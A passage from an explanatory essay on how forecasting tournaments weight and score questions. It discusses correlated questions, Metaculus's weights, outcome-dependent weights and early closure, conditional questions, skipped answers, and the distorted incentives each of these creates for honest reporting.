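Two questions therefore have a combined weight of about 1.06, three have 1.5 and six have 2.4. For questions that are similar but not logically linked, such as the favourability ratings of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris on two different dates, Metaculus relied on judgement. Around 60% of the questions in its analysis had weights between 0.4 and 0.6, and the rest had a weight of 1.

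The formula, which depends only on the size of the group, agrees with the effective number if the correlation is 0.89 in a group of two, 0.50 in a group of three and 0.30 in a group of six. There is no obvious reason why pairs should be so much more closely related than larger groups. Still, the table above suggests that errors of this kind matter much less than giving every question full weight.

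Very large groups are a bigger problem. Metaculus gives the example of 64 questions, one per team, on whether that team will win the March Madness college basketball championship. The formula gives them a combined weight of about six, which Metaculus considers a big improvement on treating them as 64 independent questions. But only one team can win, so most of the questions are very likely to resolve No, and good forecasters will barely differ on them.

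Suppose one forecaster gives the eventual champion a probability of 0.20 and another gives it 0.10, and each divides the remaining probability equally among the other 63 teams. With full weights and logarithmic scores multiplied by 100, the first forecaster leads by 79 points across the 64 questions, close to the 69-point lead that a single multiple-choice question about the champion would have given. The formula reduces the 79-point lead to about 7. The largest group in the tournament had only six questions, and Metaculus described the weights as reasonable for small groups.

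When Metaculus repeats a question, it gives the first round a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on, so four rounds have a combined weight of about 2.08. By contrast, 100 identical questions would each have a weight of 1/100, for a combined weight of 1. The difference is reasonable because the world may have changed between rounds. The weights still fall because each new question is related to the earlier ones, and because forecasters may be able to copy other people's earlier answers.

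The weights had a large effect on the leaderboard in September 2024. One of Metaculus's own bots rose from 13th to 6th, partly because three poor forecasts about geomagnetic storms had a combined weight of 1.5 instead of 3. Another bot fell from 18th to 36th, although it had answered more than 100 questions. Metaculus saw these changes as a sign of how noisy the rankings were. The changes do not prove that the weighted ranking was closer to the forecasters' true skill. Better evidence would be that the weighted ranking predicted results on later questions more accurately than the unweighted one.

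Metaculus also uses the weights when it tests whether a difference between forecasters could be due to chance. It calculates the margin of error using the sum of the weights instead of the number of questions. In the tournament with 20 independent questions and ten related ones, suppose the related questions have a correlation of 0.5. If the weights match that correlation, the method is correct, because the weights add up to the effective number of questions, 21.8. With full weights, the test would use 30 when the effective number is 12, making the margin of error too small by a factor of about 1.6. Metaculus acknowledges that its method does not capture all the relationships between questions.

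For its 2025 contest with the investment firm Bridgewater, Metaculus chose a simpler rule, under which the weights in each group add up to 1. In a group of three questions about the exchange rates of different currencies, each question has a weight of about a third. The advertised total of 50 questions was the total weight, and forecasters could look up the weight of every question in a group. The rule is easy to explain and doesn't require an estimate of the correlation. By the calculations above, it works well for closely related questions but gives too little weight to large groups of weakly related ones.

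The AI tournaments have continued to use weights. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus multiplied some of the bots' scores by weights between 0 and 1, but gave a weight of 1 to every question that its professional forecasters also answered. It did the same in spring 2026. Wilson (2026) reports in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* that if all the weights had been 1, the same ten bots would have ranked highest on the questions that only bots answered, with 8th and 10th place swapped.

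That ranking decided which bots formed the team that competed against the professionals, so the weights didn't affect who was on it. The small effect fits the expectation that weights matter less when there are many questions, since the bots had 198 questions that the professionals didn't. But the check covers only the top ten bots, which were hard to tell apart anyway. According to Wilson, their average scores ranged from 13.2 to 18.9, while a typical confidence interval was about 8.5 points wide.

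### Where forecasters spend their effort

Weights also affect how much research is worth doing. Suppose an hour of research would move a forecaster's belief about an event from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2, with equal probability. The expected Brier penalty would fall from 0.25 to 0.16, so the hour would lower the expected weighted penalty by 0.09 times the question's weight.

In a group of ten questions, some research helps with every answer and some with only one. For mpox, evidence about how fast the virus is spreading helps with every country, while details of one country's testing policy help mainly with that country. If an hour of research on the shared cause improved all ten forecasts by the same amount, it would be worth 0.90 with full weights, ten times as much as an hour on an independent question. If the whole group counts as one question, that hour is worth 0.09, the same as an hour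 on an independent question. But an hour on a single country is then worth only 0.009, so most forecasters would do better to spend it elsewhere. An organiser who wants careful forecasts for each country has to give the group more weight and accept a noisier total score.

Adding up separate scores can also be an inefficient way to reward effort. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) study a forecaster who decides once whether to research a whole set of questions. The total score must stay between 0 and 1, and the organiser wants research to raise the expected score as much as possible. The work grew out of peer grading, where teachers want students to read the assignments they assess carefully.

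Suppose there are ten yes-or-no questions, each with a prior probability of 0.5, and research has a 10% chance of revealing each answer. If the organiser adds up ten scores, each can be worth at most 0.1. Under the best score for a single question, learning the answer raises a forecaster's expected score from half the maximum to the full maximum, so each revealed answer adds 0.05. Research reveals one answer on average, so the expected gain is 0.05.

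The organiser could instead score only the question on which the forecaster's report implies the highest expected score, and make it worth up to 1. The forecaster then gains 0.5 if research reveals at least one answer. The probability of that is about 0.65, so the expected gain is about 0.33. With 100 questions and a 1% chance of revealing each answer, the expected gain is 0.005 from adding separate scores and 0.32 from scoring only the one question. Li and colleagues prove that in the worst case the loss from adding separate scores grows in proportion to the number of questions. Scoring only the one question always preserves at least an eighth of the best possible incentive, even if the questions are correlated.

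Few tournaments could adopt this rule as it stands. It is proper only in the looser sense, because forecasters gain nothing from honest reports on questions that will not count. Li and colleagues note that mixing in a small amount of a strictly proper score fixes this, but the incentive on most questions would still be weak. The loss from adding scores also comes from the limit on the total. An organiser who could make each of the ten questions worth up to 1 would lose nothing by adding them.

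Tournament forecasters usually decide which questions to research one at a time. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) analyses this case, again with a limit on the total score. Each task has a cost c and a probability p that effort reveals the answer. The smallest maximum score that makes the effort worthwhile is 2c/p. If the cost is 0.01 and the probability is 0.5, the scoring rule gives 0.04 for a correct answer, 0.02 for "don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer. Effort then raises the expected score from 0.02 to 0.03, which just covers the cost. If the task scores are simply added together, the maximums for 25 tasks reach a total limit of 1.

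The organiser can include more tasks by adding the scores and cutting off the total at a floor and a ceiling. With many small tasks, good and bad luck largely cancel, so the total rarely reaches either limit. This works less well when tasks take a lot of effort and that effort seldom reveals an answer. For that case, Hartline and colleagues use a threshold rule, which pays the full amount for enough correct answers and nothing if any answer is wrong. Someone with too few answers can say so and receive a smaller payment, equal to what guessing the rest would be worth. They prove that the better of the two methods always achieves at least 1/1091 of the best possible value. That guarantee is very weak in practice, but it does not get worse as the number of tasks grows. The proof assumes that the tasks are independent, so it does not directly cover groups of related questions.

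A ceiling also needs careful design because it can make a sum of proper scores improper. Suppose a forecaster earns 1 minus the Brier penalty on each of two independent questions, with the total capped at 1.5, and believes each event has a probability of 0.7. Honest reports have an expected total of about 1.42, while reporting 0.5 on both questions earns 0.75 on each regardless of the outcomes, for a guaranteed total of 1.5.

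## Keeping weights independent of outcomes

Organisers often care more about one answer than the other. Failing to foresee a war seems worse than predicting one that never comes, so they might give a question about war extra weight if the war happens. This is an *outcome-dependent weight*, and it removes the guarantee that honest reports are best. Few organisers introduce one on purpose. It more often arises when a question drops out of the average, or stops adding to it, because of what happened.

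### The best report

Suppose a question has weight a if the answer is Yes and weight b if it is No. A forecaster who believes that Yes has probability p expects a report of r to bring a Brier penalty of

ap(1 − r)² + b(1 − p)r².

Dividing this by ap + b(1 − p) doesn't change which report is best, because that number doesn't depend on r. The two coefficients then add up to 1, so the result is the ordinary expected penalty for someone who believes that Yes has probability

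q = ap / [ap + b(1 − p)].

The best report is therefore q. The same is true for the logarithmic score and any other proper score, because the argument relies only on the Brier score being proper. The best report multiplies the forecaster's own odds by a/b. If Yes counts triple, a forecaster with even odds does best to report odds of three to one, or a probability of 0.75.

The weight on one question can also depend on the answer to another. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, describe a general result by the statisticians Gneiting and Ranjan that covers this case. The forecaster takes every possible combination of outcomes, multiplies its probability by the weight that would then apply, and rescales the products so that they add up to 1. For a yes-or-no question this gives

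best report = (sum of probability × weight over outcomes where the answer is Yes) / (sum of probability × weight over all outcomes).

The simpler formula still works if a stands for the average weight the forecaster expects given Yes, and b for the average given No.

Take the earlier forecaster who gives a probability of 0.6 to a record high in share prices and 0.6 to avoiding a recession, and thinks the two tend to go together. The forecaster puts 0.50 on a record high without a recession, 0.10 on a record high with one, 0.10 on neither and 0.30 on a recession without a record high. If the record-high question counts double in a recession, the best report on it is

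(0.50 + 2 × 0.10) / (0.50 + 2 × 0.10 + 0.10 + 2 × 0.30) = 0.7 / 1.4 = 0.5.

A forecaster who thought the events were independent would still do best to report 0.6. The correlation made no difference to the best report when the weights were fixed, but here it causes the whole distortion. Organisers can't avoid the problem by choosing a second event they consider unrelated, because the distortion depends on whether the forecaster thinks the events are related.

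### A major war and any war

Forecasters in a tournament predict whether a major war will begin this year and whether any war, major or not, will begin. The first event entails the second. One forecaster believes the probability is 0.3 for a major war and 0.4 for any war. The organisers want to reward people who foresee a catastrophe, so they give the first question a weight of 3 if a major war begins and 1 otherwise. The second question always has a weight of 1.

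On the first question, the best report is

3 × 0.3 / (3 × 0.3 + 0.7) = 0.9 / 1.6 = 0.5625.

On the second it is still 0.4. The forecaster gets the best expected total by calling a major war more likely than a war.

| Reports (major war, any war) | Expected penalty, major war | Expected penalty, any war | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.4 (honest) | 0.504 | 0.240 | 0.744 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 (best coherent pair) | 0.400 | 0.250 | 0.650 |
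| 0.5625 and 0.4 (best of all) | 0.394 | 0.240 | 0.634 |

The theorem of Predd and colleagues does not apply here, because the extra weight makes the score on the first question improper. The pair in the last row has a lower expected total than any other pair, so no other pair can do at least as well in every outcome.

A weight of three produces the contradiction, since any multiplier above about 1.56 raises the best report on a major war above 0.4.

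If the organisers instead tripled the weights of both questions if a major war occurred, the best reports would be 0.5625 and 0.625. These are even further from the forecaster's beliefs, but they would pass a consistency check because both come from the same reweighted distribution. Contradictions appear only when the outcome changes the weights of linked questions by different amounts.

### Judging forecasters only after disasters

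In the most extreme case, one outcome gets a weight of zero. If people look back at forecasts of an event only when it has happened, then b is 0, and anyone who thinks the event is possible at all does best by reporting 1. Forecasters judged this way can either give their real probabilities and look foolish after a disaster, or predict disaster every time. Lerch and colleagues call this the *forecaster's dilemma*.

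In one of their examples, newspapers credited the economists who had predicted the financial crisis of 2007–08 with superior foresight, without asking how often the same people had predicted crises that never came. In another, an Italian court in 2012 convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public before the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

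Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 observations of a partly predictable quantity to show the size of the effect. The "perfect" forecaster knows the true distribution each time, but not the result. The "unconditional" forecaster knows only the long-run distribution. The "extremist" has the same information as the perfect forecaster but adds 2.5 to every forecast, which is two and a half standard deviations of the quantity. The table shows their average squared errors and their scores under the *continuous ranked probability score*, which applies a Brier penalty at every possible cut-off instead of a few chosen ones. Lower numbers are better.

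| Forecaster | Squared error, all cases | Ranked score, all cases | Squared error, highest 5% | Ranked score, highest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 0.46 | 2.12 | 0.96 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 0.57 | 4.30 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 2.05 | 1.61 | 0.79 |

The extremist does best on the highest 5% of results despite being by far the worst forecaster overall. This reversal happens only when the quantity is hard to predict. With good enough information, the perfect forecaster also wins on the extreme cases. Most tournament questions about wars and crashes are hard to predict.

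Sorting cases by what the forecaster said, as in a calibration check, is safer. But this would not work as a rule for deciding which questions count, because forecasters could then choose their own weights.

### Questions that close early

Averaging daily scores within each question, as the ACE tournament did, can also make weights depend on outcomes. A question such as "Will the minister resign this year?" usually closes as soon as the minister resigns, and otherwise stays open until the end of the year. The number of days in the average, and therefore the weight of each day's score, then depends on the outcome.

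Suppose organisers plan to keep a question open for 100 days. A forecaster believes there is a 0.1 probability that the event will happen on day 10, and otherwise it will not happen at all. If it happens, each of the first ten daily reports makes up a tenth of the average. If it doesn't, each makes up a hundredth. The early reports therefore count ten times as much when the answer is Yes, and the best one is

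0.1 × 10 / (0.1 × 10 + 0.9) = 1 / 1.9, or about 0.53.

After day 10 the forecaster can report 0. The expected penalty is about 0.047, compared with 0.082 for someone who honestly reports 0.1 for the first ten days.

Usually the event could happen on any day. If the same 10% chance is spread evenly over the 100 days, the best first-day report is about 0.37. By day 50, if nothing has happened, the honest probability is about 0.054 and the best report is about 0.073. The distortion is largest at the beginning, when an early Yes would increase the weight of a day's report by the largest factor.

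Dividing by the planned number of days fixes this. If a question is planned to run for 100 days, each daily report has a weight of 1/100 even if the question resolves after ten, so honest reporting is again the best strategy. Metaculus uses this method, setting scores to zero from the day a question resolves until its planned closing date. As a result, people who correctly predicted an early Yes get surprisingly small scores, which the Metaculus FAQ explains using the question of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. Without the zeros, a forecaster could gain by starting near 100%, because only a Yes can come early, and lowering the forecast later.

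Any other constant could replace the zeros, because a constant doesn't depend on the report. But carrying the last report forward to the planned date would bring back the extra weight on Yes. If the event happened on day 10, that day's report would also count for the remaining 90 days.

Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, used a rule with this flaw. *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts* (Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann, 2020) gives the formula, which comes from the company Cultivate Labs. For each day on which a forecaster has a standing forecast, the rule subtracts the median Brier penalty of everyone forecasting that day from the forecaster's own. It then adds up these differences and divides by the number of days the question "was forecastable". Subtracting the median has almost no effect on the forecaster's best report, but the divisor has a large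 effect if it shrinks when the event happens.

According to Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, the period used to measure participation shrinks when a question resolves early. If a question planned for 100 days resolves after ten, anyone who forecast on those ten days gets full participation. In their main example, an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question resolves No after a year. The best report for the first two weeks is about 74%. In another example, a two-year question has a 1% chance of resolving Yes after one day. The paper gives the best report as 99.86%, but that figure comes from entering 1 instead of 0.01 in its formula. The correct figure is about 88%, still far above the actual probability of 1%.

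Good Judgment, the company behind the site, told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem and had raised it during the ACE tournament, where the other participants voted against a correction. It also said that its professional superforecasters used a platform with a proper scoring rule.

The flaw's effect on actual forecasts is harder to establish. Sempere and Lawsen point to a question on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021, on which the site's consensus started suspiciously high. They doubt that anyone deliberately inflated their forecasts, and suggest that people may have learned to do so from the scores they received. This one question is weak evidence, since forecasters may really have expected a resignation.

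The flaw could also have affected research on combining forecasts. The team that won the ACE tournament pushed its averaged probabilities towards 0 or 1, which is called *extremizing*. If an event has a 60% chance of happening halfway through a question's planned duration and no chance afterwards, then under the flawed score, reporting 60% during the first half has an expected penalty of 0.168, while reporting 75% has one of 0.150. Some of the apparent benefit of extremizing might therefore have come from the score. Sempere and Lawsen guess that the effect was small, and the winning team's lead was probably too large for the effect to have changed who won.

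Schuler and colleagues instead objected that the formula didn't penalise late mistakes enough. They proposed weighting each day's penalty by the square root of the day's number and dividing the total by the sum of those weights. If that sum stops when the question closes, the early distortion gets worse. In the 100-day example, the best report for the first ten days rises from 0.53 to about 0.77. Summing the weights over the planned number of days would remove the distortion from this score too.

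### Scoring only resolved questions

A similar problem arises when organisers test AI systems on old questions to avoid waiting months for answers, and keep only the questions that have since resolved. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021 on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. An AI system that knows it is taking the test in 2025 can work out the answer is No, because the question has already resolved and she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

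If a question counts only once it has resolved, a forecaster's best report is the probability of Yes given that it has resolved. For "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?", in a test set collected in early 2024, that probability is 1, because a No could not be confirmed until 2036 and so has a weight of zero.

Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a test set by Halawi and co-authors had resolved early in this way and needed no forecasting. In a set by Tao and co-authors, at least 10% were trivial for the same reason. If a system's honest forecast on such questions would be 0.3 and the events had in fact happened, reporting 1 instead lowers its average Brier score by about 0.019 when these questions make up 3.8% of the set, and by 0.049 when they make up 10%. A system that overestimates how often dramatic things happen will also look better than it should,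 even if it hasn't noticed the pattern.

Writing questions after the fact introduces the same bias less visibly. News articles report what happened more often than what didn't, so questions based on them lean towards events that occurred. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could correctly answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in one such set. Adding versions of the questions altered to have the opposite answer helps, but many remain too specific for anyone to have asked in advance.

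Organisers of a live tournament can make the same mistake when they publish a leaderboard halfway through. Suppose there are 100 questions with a deadline at the end of the year, each about an event with a 10% chance, and half of the events that will happen have happened by June. About five questions have then resolved, all of them Yes. A forecaster who reported 0.1 throughout has an average penalty of 0.81, while one who reported 0.5 throughout has 0.25. By the end of the year, the honest forecaster can expect an average of 0.09, while the other's remains 0.25. If the organisers award prizes or select a team in June, they will probably choose the wrong person.

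Forecasters may care less about points that arrive late, even when the final score is correct. Sempere and Lawsen quote a highly ranked forecaster on the platform CSET-Foretell on a question about whether the US government would sue one of three technology companies by January 2025. The forecaster wrote that a Yes would soon bring many points, while a No would take years, by which time the points would probably no longer matter. Someone who values those later points half as much and believes the probability of Yes is 0.3 does best to report 0.3/(0.3 + 0.35), or about 0.46. Organisers can reduce this incentive by choosing shorter deadlines.

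For test sets, Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. This leaves fewer questions, but each counts equally whatever its outcome. Questions that forecasters choose to skip also drop out of an average and need a different remedy.

### Conditional questions

Outcome-dependent weights are sometimes exactly what an organiser needs. A forecast of a recession if interest rates rise, for example, has a weight of 1 if they rise and 0 if they don't, so the formula for the best report becomes

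(probability that rates rise and there is a recession) / (probability that rates rise).

The best report on a conditional question is the conditional probability, which is what the question asks for. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.4 probability to a rise in rates, and thinks the chance of a recession is 0.5 if they rise and 0.15 if they don't. The best report on the chance of a recession if rates rise is 0.5, although the forecaster's overall probability of a recession is only 0.29. This report is honest because everyone knows it is a conditional probability. Resolved-only test sets also reward a conditional probability, the probability given that the question has resolved, but they go wrong because readers take the reports to be ordinary forecasts.

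A conditional question gives forecasters a weaker incentive because it may never count. If the forecaster believes the condition has probability c, misreporting by d adds c × d² to the expected penalty. Misreporting by ten percentage points adds 0.004 when c is 0.4, but only 0.0001 when c is 0.01, so organisers should expect little effort on questions with very unlikely conditions. They could raise the weights of these questions in advance, but the score would then depend heavily on the few conditions that came true.

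The forecaster also must not be able to influence whether the condition holds. Chen and Kash, in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, study forecasts that are conditional on a decision, such as whether a project will succeed if a company funds it. Suppose a company funds whichever of two projects has the higher reported chance of success, and scores only the forecast for that project. An adviser believes the chances are 0.6 and 0.1. If the adviser reports these honestly, the company funds the first project and the adviser's expected Brier penalty is 0.24. If the adviser instead reports 0.05 and 0.1, the company funds the second project and the expected penalty falls to 0.09. The score on each conditional question is proper, but the adviser gains by steering the company towards the project whose result is easier to predict.

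### Can importance vary with other outcomes?

The same problem arises in philosophy, where those who judge beliefs by their accuracy usually assume a proper score for each belief and add up the scores. Levinstein (2018), in *An objection of varying importance to epistemic utility theory*, objects that some beliefs matter more than others, and that how much they matter can depend on what the world is like. For example, Bill wants to know all about the lives of the most talented singers. An accurate belief about where Beyoncé was born matters to him if she is one of them, but not otherwise.

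Levinstein proves that no score can allow for this while also being additive, proper, differentiable and *truth-directed*, which means that moving beliefs closer to the truth always improves the score. The proof compares two sets of beliefs that agree about the question but disagree about how important it will be. In the share-price example, the forecaster's best report on a record high was 0.5. Now move 0.1 of probability from "record high without a recession" to "record high with a recession". The forecaster still believes that a record high has probability 0.6, so a proper score would require a report of 0.6 both before and after. But the best report rises to

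(0.40 + 2 × 0.20) / (0.40 + 2 × 0.20 + 0.10 + 2 × 0.30) = 0.8 / 1.5, or about 0.53.

The same shift changes the best report whenever the weight differs between two outcomes that give the question the same answer.

Janda (2023), in *A scoring rule and global inaccuracy measure for contingent varying importance*, accepts the theorem but points out that it assumes the weight multiplies a score that is already proper. Janda instead multiplies the weight by an improper score, chosen so that its distortion cancels the one caused by the weight. For a given probability of the event, the method works out the distorted report that would be best under the weights. It then scores that probability as if the forecaster had submitted the distorted report.

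In the war example, a report of 0.3, the given probability, moves to 0.5625, the distorted report. Reports of 0 and 1 stay where they are, and reports between these points move in proportion. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.3 can now submit 0.3 and get the lowest possible expected penalty, 0.394.

In a tournament, the given probability is hard to obtain. In the philosophical setting it is the believer's own, but organisers run a tournament because they don't know what each forecaster believes. If they use their own estimate of 0.3, a forecaster who believes 0.2 does best to report about 0.23, and one who believes 0.5 does best to report 0.60. The original weights would have distorted these reports more, to 0.43 and 0.75. Still, only forecasters who are already certain or who agree with the organisers' estimate have a reason to be honest. Janda concedes that requiring the probability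 is "a demanding assumption" and offers no way around it.

The reply therefore answers the philosophical question of whether such a score can exist, but it doesn't give organisers one they can use when a question's importance depends on other events. They would need the forecaster's probability for each combination of outcomes, which reports on separate yes-or-no questions don't provide.

### Weights that work

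The easiest repair is to give an important question a high weight in advance and keep that weight whatever happens. If the major-war question has a weight of 3 under both answers, the best reports are 0.3 and 0.4 again. To find hidden weights, organisers can take a single report and write down its score's multiplier if the answer is Yes and if it is No. They should do the same for every other event that could change the multiplier, including early closure, and for any rescaling applied while training an AI system.

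A fixed weight also triples the penalty for false alarms, which the organisers may not want. If the weight depends only on the question's own answer, they can treat the two mistakes differently and still have a proper score. Levinstein accepts that at least some cases of this kind are manageable. The method comes from a general recipe by Brehmer and Gneiting, which Janda adapted. The organisers convert each report r into

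q = ar / [ar + b(1 − r)]

and then apply the weighted Brier penalty to q, charging a(1 − q)² for Yes and b × q² for No. Forecasters want q to equal the distorted best report, and an honest r produces exactly that. The organisers make the adjustment that forecasters would otherwise have made themselves. With weights of 3 and 1, the penalties on the major-war question are as follows.

| Report | Penalty if a major war happens | Penalty if it doesn't | Expected penalty for a belief of 0.3 |
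|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.69 | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.004 | 0.93 | 0.65 |

A forecaster who is certain there will be no major war receives a penalty of 3 if one happens, while a forecaster who is certain of a war that doesn't happen receives a penalty of 1. This gives the organisers the asymmetry they wanted, and because the score is proper, forecasters no longer benefit from making contradictory reports.

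For questions about quantities, such as inflation or the number of deaths in a conflict, Lerch and colleagues describe *threshold-weighted* scores. Organisers who care about high inflation can use the ranked probability score and give more weight to its high cut-offs. Each weight is tied to a cut-off, so it stays the same whatever inflation turns out to be. In effect, the organisers set fixed weights for a set of nested questions. In the simulation, counting only the cut-offs in the highest 5% of the range of results restored the correct ranking, with penalties of 0.018 for the perfect forecaster, 0.019 for the unconditional one and 0.575 for the extremist.

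If the lower cut-offs get no weight, forecasters have no reason to be honest about them. A weight that rises gradually and never reaches zero avoids this. In the simulation, such a weight gave penalties of 0.053, 0.062 and 0.673.

The logarithmic score has a similar variant, the *censored likelihood score*. It scores forecasters on the probability density they gave to the exact result if that result falls in the important range, and otherwise only on the total probability they gave to values outside the range. A related version ignores results outside the range and rescales the forecast inside it, so the question becomes how high inflation will be if it is high. That version does not penalize forecasters for being wrong about whether inflation will be high.

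Organisers who only want to find out who forecasts best may not need these variants. Lerch and colleagues tested how reliably different scores distinguish a correct forecast distribution from a slightly wrong one. The ordinary logarithmic score did about as well as the weighted scores, and much better than those that counted only the far tail. Ordinary outcomes also carry information about skill, and a score that concentrates on extremes discards much of it.

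## Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

A forecaster who skips a question in effect sets its weight to zero. Most public tournaments allow this, so two forecasters' totals often cover different questions, and the organisers have to decide how to score a missing answer. Their decision affects which questions people answer and sometimes what forecasts they report.

### When skipping pays

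Suppose the organisers rank forecasters by their mean Brier penalty on the questions they answered. A forecaster has answered n questions with a mean penalty of m and is considering another, about an event they believe has probability p. An honest report has an expected penalty of p(1 − p), so the expected new mean is

m + [p(1 − p) − m] / (n + 1).

Answering helps only if p(1 − p) is below the mean, m. If m is 0.16, the forecaster breaks even at probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 and does best to skip any question in between, even if they know its probability exactly.

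Sempere's *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* describes the same incentive but gives too narrow a range of probabilities to skip. Its rule is that a forecaster with a Brier score of b² should skip questions with probabilities between b and 1 − b, or between 0.4 and 0.6 for a score of 0.16. This rule considers only the penalty if the likelier outcome occurs. A forecaster who assigns a probability of 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.21, which is also worse than 0.16.

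A forecaster gets the lowest expected mean score by answering only the question they are most certain about. Requiring a minimum number of answers makes this less extreme. For part of its analysis, *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) included only people who had forecast at least ten questions in a season. Under a plain mean, a minimum like that would lead people to answer only the ten questions they are most certain about.

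Organisers lose information when forecasters skip questions to protect their mean penalty. Suppose a forecaster believes that a treaty has a 0.6 chance of entering into force by the end of 2027 and a 0.9 chance by the end of 2028. The expected penalties are 0.24 and 0.09, so a forecaster with a mean penalty of 0.16 answers the second question and skips the first. Readers learn that the treaty will probably be in force by the end of 2028, which may have been obvious, but not how likely it is to be in force a year earlier. A consistency check won't reveal the problem, because any subset of a coherent set of forecasts is also coherent.

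Skipping can also make honest reports a mistake. Suppose a forecaster answers question A, believing that Yes has probability 0.3, and can wait for the result before deciding whether to answer question B, a coin toss with a certain penalty of 0.25. If A turns out to be No, the penalty is small and the forecaster skips B. If A turns out to be Yes, the penalty is large, and answering B brings the mean down. The score on A therefore counts in full after a No but only half after a Yes, and the best report is

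0.3 × 0.5 / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7) = 0.15 / 0.85, or about 0.18.

The expected final mean is 0.161, compared with 0.174 for someone who reports 0.3 and then uses the same strategy with B. The forecaster has made the weighting depend on the outcome by choosing when to stop.

### Filling the gaps

The simplest remedy is to require every forecaster to answer every question, which makes the weights fixed again. This rule is easy to impose on an AI system but much harder on volunteers.

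Organisers can instead fill in a missing answer. If they enter f for a forecaster who believes the probability is p, the forecaster's expected penalty for that question is p(1 − p) + (p − f)². Answering honestly lowers that penalty by (p − f)², so the forecaster never expects a worse score from doing so. A default of 0.5 gives people a strong reason to answer questions they are confident about, while a default equal to the crowd's median gives them a reason to answer when they think the crowd is wrong.

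A third option is to score each answer relative to the crowd and give zero for a skip. If c is the crowd's report, the expected gain from answering is the crowd's expected penalty minus the forecaster's, which is again (p − c)². For a fixed set of questions, adding up these gains produces the same ranking as filling in the crowd's report for skipped questions and averaging over all the questions. The two totals differ only by the crowd's own penalty, which is the same for everyone. Sempere suggests that people may still experience the rules differently, because filling in the crowd's report visibly penalizes them for skipping a question that the crowd forecast badly.

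BenRoesch, a developer at Cultivate Labs, which builds the platform for Good Judgment Open, replied to Sempere's post that relative scores largely solve the problem. They give people a reason to forecast wherever they think they can improve on the crowd, so organisers don't need to require answers, and copying the crowd earns no more than skipping. His argument holds if organisers add up the relative scores, but averaging them over the questions answered brings back the incentive to skip, because any gain smaller than a forecaster's average lowers that average.

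The table shows how the rules treat two questions. On the first, the crowd reports 0.5 and the forecaster believes 0.6. On the second, both are at 0.9.

| Rule | Crowd 0.5, belief 0.6 | Crowd 0.9, belief 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean penalty on answered questions, now 0.16 | Skip (expected penalty 0.24) | Answer (expected penalty 0.09) |
| Missing answers count as 0.5 | Answer (saves 0.01) | Answer (saves 0.16) |
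| Missing answers count as the crowd's report | Answer (saves 0.01) | No difference |
| Sum of relative scores | Answer (gains 0.01) | No difference |
| Mean relative score on answered questions, now 0.02 | Skip (gain below 0.02) | Skip (no gain) |

A plain mean gives forecasters an incentive to answer the question where they have nothing to add and skip the one where they do. In the last row, answering is worthwhile only if the forecaster disagrees with the crowd by more than about 0.14 (the square root of 0.02).

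Whether forecasters can earn points by copying the crowd depends on how the organisers define the crowd's score. Good Judgment Open subtracts the median penalty, so with an odd number of forecasters, someone who submits the median report gets zero. Metaculus' peer score subtracts the average of the others' logarithmic scores. A suitable compromise between their reports always scores better than that average. If two other forecasters report 0.4 and 0.8, a third who reports 0.62 gets about 9 points however the question resolves. A forecaster with no information of their own can honestly adopt the compromise, so this does not distort reports. But a sum of peer scores rewards people for answering many questions on which others disagree.

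The result that answering never hurts also assumes that the forecaster has all the information in the crowd's forecast. If the organisers will fill in blanks with a later, better-informed crowd forecast, a forecaster may do better by not answering. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* avoids this problem by comparing each forecast with the median of the preceding 11 forecasts from different people. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), a study of a tournament that combined human and machine forecasts, filled in the median score for each day before a person's first forecast, so people who started late neither gained nor lost relative to the typical forecaster on the days they missed.

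BenRoesch conceded that relative scores leave some imperfect incentives in edge cases, but said that getting people to forecast at all was a much bigger problem. That is a good reason to keep answers optional on a platform that mainly wants an accurate crowd forecast, but a weaker one when the aim is to find the best forecaster. Someone who gains 0.01 on each of 100 questions finishes ahead of someone who gains 0.03 on each of 20, but you can't tell from their totals who would do better on the same questions.

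### Dividing by the spread

Some researchers also adjust for how much scores vary on each question. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), which tried to identify good forecasters from their written explanations, noted that people could lower their Brier scores by choosing easier questions. It therefore subtracted the mean score on each question and divided by the standard deviation. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* standardised scores the same way for each question and day.

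Subtracting the mean is harmless, but the standard deviation depends on the outcome. Suppose half the crowd reports 0.1 and half reports 0.3. If the answer is No, their penalties are 0.01 and 0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.04. If it is Yes, they are 0.81 and 0.49, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives the question four times as much weight after a No. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.2 would do best to report

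0.2 / (0.2 + 4 × 0.8), or about 0.06.

Standardising scores afterwards does not affect incentives if forecasters never expected to be judged that way. However, the comparison still favours forecasters who lean the same way as the crowd but more strongly than the evidence justifies. Dividing scores by a number chosen before the outcome is known would avoid both this bias and the distorted incentives.

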